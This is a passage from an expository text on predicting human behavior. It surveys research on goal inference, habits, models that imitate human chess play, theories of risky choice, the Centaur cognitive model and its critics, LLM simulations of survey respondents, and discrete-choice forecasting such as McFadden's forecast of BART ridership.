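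A skeptic can try to explain these results without goals by using narrower rules. Infants may expect a hand to return to the toy it touched before, and a character to choose whatever it climbed the higher wall to reach. Those rules would explain some of the experiments, but the others would need separate rules for wide gaps, steep slopes and long drops. A single estimate of how much the character wants the goal explains them all. That makes it the simpler explanation, but doesn't refute the skeptic. The best experiment to distinguish the two explanations would combine obstacles that infants have never seen together and test whether their expectations still follow the total difficulty.

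### How much behavior is habit

Even an observer who is very good at inferring goals gains little from that skill when the other person is acting out of habit. In *Habits in Everyday Life*, Wendy Wood, Jeffrey Quinn and Deborah Kashy (2002) measured how common habitual action is by having people record once an hour what they were doing, thinking and feeling. They counted an action as habitual if the person did it almost every day and usually in the same place. In one of their two diary studies, 43 percent of the recorded actions met that standard. People were often thinking about something else during habitual actions, and less often during other actions.

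The 43 percent figure is better read as a rough measure of how much behavior an observer could forecast from frequency and place alone, not as the share of behavior that has no goal. Someone who makes coffee every morning while thinking about work still ends up with coffee, and probably started doing it because she wanted some.

Judith Ouellette and Wendy Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, pooled studies that measured people's past behavior, stated intentions and later behavior. They estimated how well past behavior and intention each predicted later behavior when the other was held fixed. For actions people can take daily or weekly in stable settings, such as wearing a seat belt, the standardized weight was 0.45 for past behavior and 0.27 for intention. For actions that come up once or twice a year, such as getting a flu shot, it was 0.12 for past behavior and 0.62 for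 intention. A forecaster who can learn only one fact about a person would therefore do better to learn her past behavior if the action is frequent and her intention if it is rare.

These weights come from correlations, and past behavior may be a proxy for a goal that hasn't changed. Someone who wore a seat belt all last week wanted to stay alive then and still does. Stated intentions are also a noisy measure of what people want. An inverse planner infers goals from past behavior, so the low weight on stated intentions doesn't show that its inferences would be useless.

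Experiments that change people's intentions avoid part of this difficulty. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 of them. On average, the interventions raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behavior by 0.36. The typical person in a treated group had stronger intentions than about 75 percent of the comparison group, but scored higher on the behavior itself than only about 64 percent. So intentions do cause behavior, but behavior changed considerably less than intentions did. Webb and Sheeran found that a change in intentions had less effect when people had little control over the behavior and when the circumstances favored habits.

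People can also keep up a habit after the desire behind it has gone. In *The Pull of the Past*, David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues (2011) gave moviegoers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the movies ate about as much of the stale kind as of the fresh, though they didn't like it. In a meeting room, people with the same habit ate much less of the stale popcorn. An observer could have used habit to predict how much they would eat in the theater. But anyone who inferred from the empty boxes that they liked the stale popcorn would have been mistaken, and would have overestimated how much they would eat in the meeting room.

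Moving to a new place has a similar effect outside the laboratory. In *Changing Circumstances, Disrupting Habits*, Wendy Wood, Leona Tam and Melissa Guerrero Witt (2005) followed students who were transferring to a new university and asked about exercising, reading the newspaper and watching television. The students' old habits survived the move when the setting stayed much the same. When the setting changed, their behavior depended more on their intentions.

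## Predicting human moves in chess and other games

The rules of chess define winning, and nearly every player is trying to win. A forecaster therefore doesn't have to infer the goal, and the remaining question is whether working out how to pursue it improves the forecast. Data are also plentiful, because people have played over a billion games on Lichess, a free website that records every move and rates each player's skill. The average rating is about 1500, and a tenth of players are above 2000.

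### Playing to win and playing like a person

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, measured how often chess programs choose the move a human player made. They used about 500,000 positions from each of nine rating bands between 1100 and 1999. They left out opening moves, which many players memorize, and moves by players with under 30 seconds left.

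Stockfish, then the computer chess champion, matched the human move 33 to 41 percent of the time, depending on the version and the players. Leela, which learned chess by playing against itself, reached 46 percent at most. Both did much better than guessing, since a typical position has 20 or more legal moves. But although both programs are designed to win and can do so better than any human, they still failed to match most human moves.

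Chess websites weaken Stockfish for human opponents by limiting how far ahead it looks. This didn't make its moves more like those of weaker players, and the strongest versions were the best predictors of human moves at almost every skill level. Adding random mistakes through Boltzmann rationality wouldn't have improved these scores either, because the best move would still be the most probable one and therefore the forecaster's first choice.

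McIlroy-Young and colleagues then trained a network based on Leela's design to predict human moves instead of winning ones, a method called behavior cloning. They made nine versions of the network, Maia, each trained on 12 million games from one rating band. Maia's input is the current position and the last six moves by each side, and it picks a move without searching ahead. The versions predicted 51 to 53 percent of moves correctly, and each was most accurate for players rated near its training band. Maia was also better than Leela at predicting people's serious mistakes.

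When the researchers added lookahead search to Maia, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points. At the time, pursuing the goal of winning seemed to make an imitation model worse at forecasting.

### Keeping search close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that search can help if it stays close to what the imitator predicts. Their objective is the expected value of a policy $\pi$ minus a penalty for departing from the imitator's policy $\tau$:

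$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is how well move $a$ is expected to turn out, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The policy that maximizes this objective is

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\big(Q(a)/\lambda\big)$$

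If the imitator considered every move equally likely, this would be Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. A trained imitator adds information about which moves people tend to play. Suppose it gives a capture 60 percent and a retreat 40 percent, and search scores the retreat 0.1 higher. The retreat's probability then rises to 64 percent if $\lambda$ is 0.1, but only to 42 percent if $\lambda$ is 1.

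For chess and Go, the team used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations and focuses mostly on moves that look strong or to which the imitator assigns high probability. This search approximately solves a similar problem, but with the divergence measured in the other direction. The table shows how often the top prediction matched the human move, using Maia for chess and a network trained on professional games for Go. The middle column gives the best result from five penalty settings, and the last column gives the result with the weakest penalty.

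| Players | Imitation alone | With search, best setting | With search, weakest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Search made every forecast worse when the penalty was too weak, which may be why search had hurt Maia in the earlier test. With the best setting, search raised prediction accuracy by about one percentage point for the strongest chess players in the table. The gain for the weakest players was so small that it could be partly due to choosing the best of five results.

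The method also worked in a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players move simultaneously and don't negotiate. It played much better than the imitator but predicted human moves with about the same accuracy.

### How long a player thinks

Using the same amount of search for everyone ignores the fact that some people look further ahead than others. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat the amount of thinking as a latent variable. Their forecast averages over the number of search steps $n$ that a player might take:

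$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_n P(n \mid \text{group})\; P(a \mid s, n)$$

The group can be players with similar ratings, players facing similar opponents, or games with the same time limit. This has the same form as averaging over possible goals, except that the goal is known and the unknown is how long the player works on it.

In chess, the imitation model predicted 42.1 percent of moves. Adding a fixed 100 steps of search raised this to 43.6 percent, and inferring the number of steps from players' ratings instead raised it to 44.2 percent. The inferred number was higher for stronger players, stronger opponents and slower games, as expected if it measures thinking. However, the imitation model was a small network trained on about six million moves, so it left more errors for search to correct than a better model would have.

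A network can also learn to predict thinking time directly. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network called Allie on 91 million games, treating moves the way a language model treats words. Allie predicts the next move, how many seconds the player will spend on it and who will win. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones. Allie can then search more in positions where it expects a person to think longer. This fits with *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025), which found that people tend to think longer when they have more to gain from thinking.

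Search raised Allie's accuracy only slightly, from 55.7 to 55.9 percent, and the benefit appeared only for players rated about 2300 or higher. Using the same amount of search in every position also gave 55.9 percent, so adjusting the amount to the predicted thinking time didn't improve the forecasts.

The adjustment made a much bigger difference when Allie played against people. Against opponents rated about 2500, Allie performed at a rating of 2136 without search, 2318 with a fixed amount of search and 2528 with the adjusted amount. One bad move can lose a game, so a small change in average accuracy can matter a lot if it affects the critical moves.

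### Larger imitators

Better imitation has since improved move prediction more than search did for Allie. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested a new network, Maia-3, on the same positions as Allie. Maia-3 predicted 57.1 percent of moves without search and with less than a quarter of Allie's parameters. The original Maia predicted 51.6 percent.

Maia-3 became substantially more accurate when it was given the previous seven positions along with the current one. The current position contains nearly everything needed to work out the best move, so the earlier positions must help mostly by providing information about the player. Monroe and colleagues suggest that people form plans and reveal weaknesses as they play. A model trained to imitate human moves could therefore infer a player's plan from recent moves without having an explicit variable for it.

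Networks like these may also use knowledge that doesn't show in the moves they predict. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) found in *Playing Dumb* that Maia-2, an earlier network in the series, represents chess concepts such as threats almost equally well whether it is predicting a beginner or an expert. Adam Karvonen had earlier decoded players' skill from a language model trained on chess games.

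The best way to test whether planning still improves predictions is to combine it with the strongest imitation model. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) used Stockfish to score Maia-3's 16 most likely moves in each position, then trained a small network to adjust Maia-3's probabilities. In fast games by players rated over 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1 to 66.1 percent.

To measure how much the scores contributed, Carlson trained two smaller-scale versions on identical data, one with the scores and one without. The scores reduced the log loss by 2.3 percent for players rated 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6 percent for those above 3000. The version without scores was only about 0.5 percent better than Maia-3, so extra training on elite games explains little of the gain. The scores helped most where Maia-3's first choice was a tactical mistake that the human player avoided.

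Many of the players in elite online games are computers. Known bots and accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules made at least three-quarters of the moves in Carlson's original data for ratings above 3000. Carlson removed these accounts, but any remaining cheats would make Stockfish look better at predicting people. However, Carlson found a similar pattern in Go, where engine scores added almost nothing for strong amateurs and about 2 percent for professionals. The gain for professionals was about as large in games from 2014 and 2015, before players could study with superhuman Go programs, as in games from 2025. Copying computers is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

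Planning still somewhat improves forecasts of the very best players' moves, even when added to a strong imitator. For ordinary chess players, the measured gains are small and come from adding planning to older imitators. Carlson had no engine scores for fast games below a 2800 rating, so the study doesn't show whether search would improve Maia-3's forecasts for ordinary players.

### Planning in a simpler game

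A planning model can also help explain how people choose moves. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, each trying to get four in a row. Their model evaluates a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and then looks ahead along the most promising moves. It also randomly omits some patterns to imitate lapses of attention.

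The model predicted 40.8 percent of the moves made by 40 people playing each other. Both tree search and the lapses were essential to this result. In an experiment with ten participants, the squares the model searched also tended to be the ones people looked at before they moved, with an average correlation of 0.54.

Another 30 people played the game over five sessions and improved by about 90 rating points. In the model, planning further ahead accounts for 36 of those points and overlooking less accounts for 46. The estimated planning depth fell when players had less time to move, which suggests that it reflects how far ahead people actually plan. The typical depth of four to six moves is less certain than the increase in depth with practice, because it depends on the model's rule for when people stop searching.

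Even so, a network trained only to imitate players forecasts this game better than the planning model does. Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023), in *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, trained networks with no built-in planning on nearly 10 million games from a phone app. On new games, the best network's log loss was 0.30 lower per move than the planning model's, so it typically gave the real move about 35 percent more probability. The researchers then looked for moves that the network predicted and the planning model missed. One resulting change, to how the model weighs defense, closed about a tenth of the gap. People may well plan roughly as the model does, but the network had learned many regularities that the model left out.

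Imitation on this scale is impossible for a game that nobody has played. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) examined the moves people made in games that were new to them. A model called the Intuitive Gamer, which pursues a game's goal with only shallow simulation, generally ranked the person's move near the top. It could do this because the rules specify the goal before anyone has played.

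### Goals the rules don't supply

Players with the same goal of winning still differ in how they play. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) adapted an imitator to individual players using only 20 games from each, which improved its accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. That is more than search added for any group of chess players in the 2021 comparison. A forecaster may gain more from knowing who is playing than from working out the best move.

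Some of what players do doesn't help them win. Allie predicted 86 percent of resignations and almost never predicted one when the player continued. Resigning guarantees a loss, so a forecaster that assumed people only wanted to win would never expect it. Zhang and colleagues describe resigning as a way to show respect for an opponent. Allie could predict it from game records without distinguishing respect from boredom or a wish to start the next game. The rules of chess don't specify how much any of these motives matters to a player.

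## Large models trained on human choices and text

In gambling experiments, as in chess, the goal is usually obvious. Participants want to win more money, but the rules don't determine how much risk a person will accept to get it. Economists and psychologists have proposed many theories of that trade-off. Gambles are easy to describe in numbers, so researchers can measure how much each theory improves forecasts.

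### Choosing between gambles

Suppose someone can have either 3 points for certain or an 80 percent chance of 4 points. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, but many people take the certain 3. *Expected utility theory* explains this by giving each payoff $x_i$ a subjective value $u(x_i)$, called its utility, and weighting it by its probability $p_i$:

$$V(A) = \sum_i u(x_i)\, p_i$$

If utility grows with the square root of the payoff, the gamble is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the certain 3 points are worth 1.73. The utility function $u$ is a reward function for money, and estimating it from choices is a simple case of inverse reinforcement learning.

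In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues collected people's choices within 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many as in the largest earlier dataset. They used a neural network to learn the shape of $u$ and made the probability of choosing gamble $A$ proportional to $\exp(\eta V(A))$. This is Boltzmann rationality, with $\eta$ in place of $\beta$.

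They then relaxed the theory in stages. In *prospect theory*, people can distort probabilities as well as payoffs, for example by treating a small chance as larger than it is, so another network also learned a weight for each probability. The least constrained network received every payoff and probability in both gambles and could combine them in any way, without computing a value for either gamble. The table shows how often each model predicted the gamble that most participants chose.

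| What the model could learn | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| A utility for each payoff | 81.4% |
| A utility for each payoff and a weight for each probability | 82.3% |
| Any function of the two gambles | 84.8% |
| When to apply each of several classic theories | 84.2% |

A single utility function for everyone came within 3.4 percentage points of the network with no theory of preference. Most of the remaining gap arose because the value people put on a payoff depended on what the other gamble offered, which a function that assigns a fixed value to each amount of money can't capture.

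The model in the last row has two utility functions and two ways of weighting probabilities, and it learns which to use for each pair of gambles. One of the learned utility functions gives losses more weight than equal gains, as prospect theory does. This model predicted new choices about as well as the unconstrained network and needed less data. With only as many problems as earlier experiments had used, theories devised by people predicted choices better than the flexible networks did. Peterson and colleagues found that the networks became more accurate than the theories as they added more problems.

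Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, tested prediction from scarce data by running a competition. Teams could train their models on 210 choice problems and then predicted the average choices in 60 new ones. A model's score was the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person better than the model did. The winner, which scored 23.7, combined a standard machine-learning algorithm with the predictions of a psychological model, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), and with features based on the ideas behind it. The best entry without machine learning scored 22.7, which was not significantly worse. The only entry without any psychological theory scored 15.2 and came 16th out of 20.

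BEAST is mainly a theory of how people evaluate gambles, rather than of what they want. It assumes that people respond to average payoffs and to how often a choice would leave them with regret, and it models their judgment as mental sampling of possible outcomes. On choices made without feedback, BEAST alone scored 15.2, while the best version of prospect theory in the comparison scored 7.2. BEAST's settings came from a larger set of choices, which may have helped, but the difference is large. BEAST improved these forecasts more than any other theory, although all the competitors could assume that people want more money.

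Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) later published the work, with tests on two large datasets, as *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*. Their hybrid of BEAST and machine learning predicted choices better than neural networks trained on extensive data. This qualifies the 2021 result that BEAST alone fell behind the best network once data were plentiful, because BEAST's predictions were still useful as an input to a learning algorithm.

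A theory can also supply training data. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes training language models on 20,000 artificial choices labeled by BEAST and a smaller set of real ones. Laidlaw and Dragan's Overcooked forecaster similarly learned from simulated games.

### One model for 160 experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, a single model built to predict people's behavior in many kinds of experiment. A theory of gambling, by contrast, makes no predictions about memory or learning. To make Centaur, they further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, on Psych-101, a collection of 160 psychological experiments with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices.

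The team wrote out each participant's session as text. A typical transcript describes two slot machines and the goal of winning the most points, then lists each key the person pressed and the points it earned. Centaur learned to predict only the key presses, so its training was a form of behavior cloning. The team left Llama's parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15 percent of the original number.

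Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the other 10 percent. They compared it with Llama without the extra training and with specialized cognitive models, such as prospect theory for gambles and reinforcement-learning models for slot machines. They also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. The table gives the log loss per choice, where lower is better.

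| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialized model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machines with three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A log loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 percent to what the person did, compared with 57 percent for the specialized models. Centaur did better than the specialized model in all but one experiment. Llama did almost as well as the specialized models even before it was trained on Psych-101. This may be because it was trained on a great deal of human writing, but it was also given each participant's earlier choices in the session and may simply have continued the pattern in them.

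The new cover story was for a well-known experiment called the two-step task. In the version Centaur was trained on, participants choose a spaceship, land on one of two planets and ask an alien for treasure. The new version replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. Participants who plan learn which planet each ship usually reaches and choose the ship for the planet that has been yielding treasure, while those who rely on habit choose whichever ship last led to treasure, even if that ship rarely reaches the planet where they found it.

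Binz and colleagues had Centaur generate whole sessions of the spaceship game, using its own earlier choices as the history. Some of the simulated players planned, some followed habit and others did both, as real participants do. This was a harder test than predicting one choice at a time, because errors could compound. The result shows that a model with no component designed for planning can reproduce the behavior of people who plan.

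The gap between Centaur and a specialized model was largest on the three-option slot machines, where the specialized model's log loss of 0.98 was only a little better than guessing. Binz and colleagues describe this result as a failure to generalize. The gap is therefore stronger evidence about how well the specialized model transfers to a new task than about how well a theory designed for three options could do. In logical reasoning, Centaur improved on Llama but still assigned people's responses a typical probability of only 19 percent.

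### Taking away the instructions

Centaur's accuracy could come from cues that have little to do with the task. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, removed crucial information from the instructions, and Centaur still predicted much better than the specialized models. But it might have inferred the missing information from the rest of the transcript. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, therefore made more drastic changes to the four tasks on which Centaur had done best.

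In one of these tasks, participants decide whether to plant trees of various shapes in two gardens, and they learn from the points they receive. In one version, Liu and Ding deleted the instructions but kept the record of trees, key presses and points. In a second, they replaced the instructions with a rule to output "J" whatever the rest of the text contained. In a third, they deleted everything except the sequence of key presses.

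Centaur beat the specialized models on all four tasks both without instructions and with the false rule. Given only the sequence of keys, it still beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat a response or alternate. They also found that Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions. The instructions therefore seem to matter, although Centaur may have done better partly because it had trained on the original format.

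The three changes test different things. Even without instructions, the tree task includes lines reporting that the person rejected a tree, got nothing and would have gotten 50 points by accepting it. An attentive reader could infer from this what the keys do and that points are worth having. The false rule is also a poor test of understanding, because Centaur was supposed to predict participants, and the record shows them pressing both keys. A good forecaster should notice that they aren't following the rule and disregard the rule.

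The result with keys alone is much more damaging. A forecaster given only a string of letters, with no information about trees, gardens or points, predicted people's choices on two tasks better than cognitive models designed for those tasks. On those tasks, at least, habits of repeating and switching could account for Centaur's whole lead over the specialized models.

Liu and Ding left the participants' own goal unchanged. A more direct experiment would give new participants the same slot machines, pay them for losing points, and give Centaur the true instructions. Its first few predictions would be the most informative, because the participants' choices would not yet have revealed their goal. If those predictions changed with the goal, Centaur's forecasts would depend on what the person wants; otherwise, it would be extending familiar behavior.

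The Centaur team didn't answer questions about the critique before Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* appeared. Their original paper partly answers the critique, because memorized details of Psych-101 can't easily explain Centaur's accurate forecasts in tasks with magic carpets or a third slot machine. Liu and Ding did not test those cases. Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute who worked on neither study, told Live Science that the critique doesn't refute the broader program but does enough to shift the burden of proof. That seems right for claims about how Centaur works, though its accuracy on new participants is not in dispute.

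### Prediction and explanation

Other critics accept that Centaur's predictions are accurate but deny that they explain much. *Centaur: A model without a theory* praises Psych-101 as a resource but rejects the idea that Centaur brings psychology closer to a unified theory. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. In a news story for *Science*, O'Grady (2025) reports that critics objected to its recall of far too many digits and its superhuman reaction times. These failures also matter for forecasting, because they suggest that Centaur can predict people's answers in ordinary memory tests without having the memory limit that shapes those answers, so its predictions fail when a test exceeds that limit.

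*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues more generally that Centaur's success on human data doesn't explain why people behave as they do rather than in some other way. The network underneath Centaur can learn almost any mapping from inputs to outputs, and researchers could have trained it just as well on irrational behavior. The paper also notes that giving human participants the same input as Centaur would mean having them study 90 percent of the records from an experiment before predicting the rest, whereas the original participants only did the task.

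*AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*, from Helmholtz Munich, where Binz works, presents Centaur as combining explanation with prediction. The team's best support for this is a case study in which they used Centaur to improve a theory. Participants had chosen between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. From the data, the language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties.

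Binz and colleagues turned this into a formal model and scored it with a measure of accuracy that penalizes complexity, where lower is better. The model scored 181.7, far worse than Centaur's 72.5. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In all of them, people had followed a more reliable expert over the majority. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies lowered the score to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's. Kuperwajs and colleagues had used a network in the same way to find what their planning model of four-in-a-row was missing.

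An opaque predictor can therefore lead researchers to an explanation, which the critics' argument doesn't rule out. But the explanation is the weighted average, and Centaur only helped researchers find it. The new rule also doesn't explain why people want the better product. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) continues the criticism. It questions whether reproducing people's behavior indicates that a model shares their cognitive mechanisms, and it calls for closer scrutiny of the fine-tuning data. None of these behavioral scores can settle whether Centaur's internal activity represents goals.

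### Simulating people in surveys

Researchers have also used language models to predict survey answers without first training the models on experiments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) gathered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants and 476 treatment effects. A treatment effect is the difference in average answers between people who saw, for example, a persuasive message and people who didn't.

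The team gave GPT-4 a short demographic profile and the text of the experiment, and asked how such a person would answer. They averaged the answers over many profiles to predict the effect of each treatment. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as high as that of human forecasters. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished and so couldn't have been in the training data. The model was good at ranking effects, but it tended to exaggerate their size.

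The profiles included political party and ideology, which are clues to what someone values, but nothing about an individual's goals. A treatment effect is also an average, so much of the difference between individuals cancels out. If GPT-4 predicted that a message about unfairness would influence people, it could have reasoned about what they care about, or it could have relied on having read about many similar messages that worked. The correlations don't show which it did.

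Joon Sung Park, Carolyn Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to predict individuals in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 Americans about their life story, work, family and political views. To simulate a person, the researchers gave a language model the whole transcript and asked it to answer as that person would.

The simulations matched about 69 percent of participants' answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. When participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answers about 81 percent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a score of 85 percent, compared with about 71 percent for simulations based on demographics alone.

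The interviews added information about individuals. People who talk for two hours about their lives reveal a lot about what they want, but they also state opinions that are close to the survey questions. When the researchers deleted a random 80 percent of each transcript, the score fell only to 79 percent, so much of the useful information was either repetitive or easy to infer from the rest. Removing only what people had said about their hopes and plans would have been a better test of whether goals mattered, but the researchers didn't do this. In economic games, where people made real choices about trusting others and sharing money, the interviews gave no clear advantage over demographics.

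### Training on beliefs, goals and stance

In *HumanLM*, Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested a method that explicitly includes what a person wants. They argue that a model trained to imitate comments learns style at the expense of substance. If someone often mocks politicians with emojis, the model may learn to add emojis and still get the person's opinion wrong.

The training method describes users along six dimensions: belief, goal, emotion, value, stance and communication style. The model reads a post and a user's profile, then describes the user along one of these dimensions, for example "empathy toward victims". Another language model scores how well the description fits the user's actual comment, and that score is the training reward. The model is also rewarded for writing complete replies that make the same points as the real one. After training, it reasons about the user's state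 before writing a reply.

Wu and colleagues distinguish values from stance with the example of someone who values honesty but tells a child that Santa Claus is real. This is close to the difference between a person's values and their goal in one episode. However, the judge infers the value from a single comment, so the reward measures whether a value is consistent with what someone wrote, not whether they would endorse it on reflection.

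The tests used six collections of real text, including news comments, book reviews and work emails. All the models in the table started from the same small language model, Qwen3-8B. A language model scored each model's reply out of 100 for how well it matched the points and attitudes in the real one.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.5 |
| Imitating real replies | 6.5 |
| Imitating real replies, with invented thoughts leading to them | 8.6 |
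| Rewards for matching replies, with reasoning | 10.4 |
| HumanLM: rewards for matching replies and descriptions of the user | 13.2 |

Training the model to imitate people made it worse than no training. The scoring may be part of the reason. An imitator learns the range of replies people might give, and a reply drawn from that range will often take the opposite side from the one real comment the judge compares it with. A log loss, like the one used for Centaur, would have credited the imitator for assigning the real reply a reasonable probability.

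It is fairer to compare HumanLM with the model trained only on rewards for replies, since both learned from the same kind of judge. In that comparison, describing the user added 2.8 points. All the scores are low, which shows how hard it is to predict what a particular person will write.

That gain comes from all six dimensions together. On a collection of Reddit discussions about personal problems, the goal and stance scores were among the most strongly correlated with reply quality. Wu and colleagues point out that most people there were giving advice and taking sides. But this is only a correlation, and a judge who thinks a reply takes the right side will probably also think it has the right goal. Wu and colleagues didn't train a version without goals, so it is unknown how much the goal dimension contributes on its own.

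In another test, 111 people responded to a Reddit post and compared their own response with three simulated ones. HumanLM's response was the most similar for 41.4 percent of them, compared with 30.6 percent for the untrained model, which also reasoned before replying, and 27.9 percent for the model trained on rewards for replies. The reward-trained model had scored higher than the untrained one on the automatic measures, so those scores are an imperfect guide to what people recognize as their own view. All three models received profiles based on participants' descriptions of their values and communication style, so HumanLM's advantage came from how it used information about the person rather than from having more of it.

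Designers often give simulated chatbot users a goal. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), one simulated user's goal is to get help creating a browser extension. Earlier simulators used hidden reasoning only to keep the user on track toward the goal. The new one also generates a hidden evaluation of the assistant's latest answer before writing the user's next message. A person can want the same extension throughout a conversation but become more or less satisfied with the help, and their next message may depend on both their goal and their satisfaction.

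## Forecasting when the situation changes

Moving to a new university can weaken students' old habits. Such a move is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those in which people use the model. Many researchers think modeling goals is especially useful for forecasting under such shifts.

Their argument treats behavior as the joint product of wants and circumstances. If $R$ is a person's reward function and $w$ is the environment, her policy is

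$$\pi = \text{Plan}(R, w)$$

A forecaster that has learned only $\pi$ can't separate the two. One that has estimated $R$ can compute the policy for a new environment, as the inverse planner did when roadwork closed the sidewalk. This method assumes that the woman still wants the same things, that she knows about the roadwork, and that she plans roughly as the model does. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the forecast can fail even if the estimate of $R$ was right.

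### The Lucas critique

Governments often ask economists to forecast the effects of untried policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticized the large statistical models that economists were using for this. The models consisted of equations fitted to past data, such as an equation relating household spending to income. Lucas argued that these equations summarize decisions people made under the old policy. People take policy into account when they decide, so a new policy can change the equations economists use to forecast its effects.

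One of his examples was that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. A government might accept permanently higher inflation to keep unemployment low. But if inflation raises employment only when it surprises firms and workers, the effect will disappear once they expect it. A forecast based on the old data would then be wrong, even if the data were accurate.

The usual remedy is to estimate things that policy is unlikely to change, such as people's preferences, and use them to predict behavior under the new policy. This is goal-based forecasting that also models what people expect. Lucas's argument explains why a pattern can break down, but it doesn't show that any particular model of preferences will predict better. To test that, economists need to make forecasts without data on the new policy and then check them against the outcome.

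### A railway that hadn't opened

In the early 1970s, the San Francisco Bay Area was building an electric railway called BART. The economist Daniel McFadden recalls in the magazine ACCESS (2002) that his team surveyed commuters in 1972 and 1973, then interviewed the 1973 group again in 1975, when the trains were running. He wanted, in his words, an "acid test" of whether his method could forecast demand for an entirely new way to travel.

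The method, discrete-choice analysis, describes each way of getting to work by features $x_j$, such as its cost and travel time. Weights $\theta$ represent how much commuters care about each feature:

$$P(j) = \frac{\exp(\theta^{\top} x_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\theta^{\top} x_k)}$$

This is Boltzmann rationality applied to commuting. Choices between cars and buses show how much people will pay to save ten minutes. The forecaster can then describe the train by the same features, such as cost and travel time, and add it to the formula as another option. The table compares the forecast shares of commuting trips with the actual ones.

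| Way of getting to work | Actual | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.2% | 6.3% |
| Bus | 12.2% | 14.9% |
| Carpool | 21.7% | 22.9% |
| Driving alone | 59.9% | 55.8% |

The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's forecast was far more accurate, but the official one was a weak benchmark. By his account, it was based loosely on a "gravity model", with "a dollop of BART boosterism" added. A gravity model estimates travel between two zones from their sizes and the distance between them. A careful pattern-based forecast without the boosterism might have come closer. Some of McFadden's accuracy was luck, since the same model was off by 2.7 percentage points for buses and 4.1 for driving alone. Still, an error of a few points is impressive for a kind of transport that the commuters in the data had not yet used.

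The formula also includes an assumption about how people choose that can make a forecast wrong even if the weights are right. Suppose a commuter drives 60 percent of the time and takes the bus 40 percent, and then a train becomes available that she likes exactly as much as the bus. The formula now gives driving 43 percent and the bus and train 29 percent each. But if she thinks of the train as another bus, we would expect her to keep driving 60 percent of the time. Economists call this the red-bus/blue-bus problem.

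### A subsidy that nobody had received

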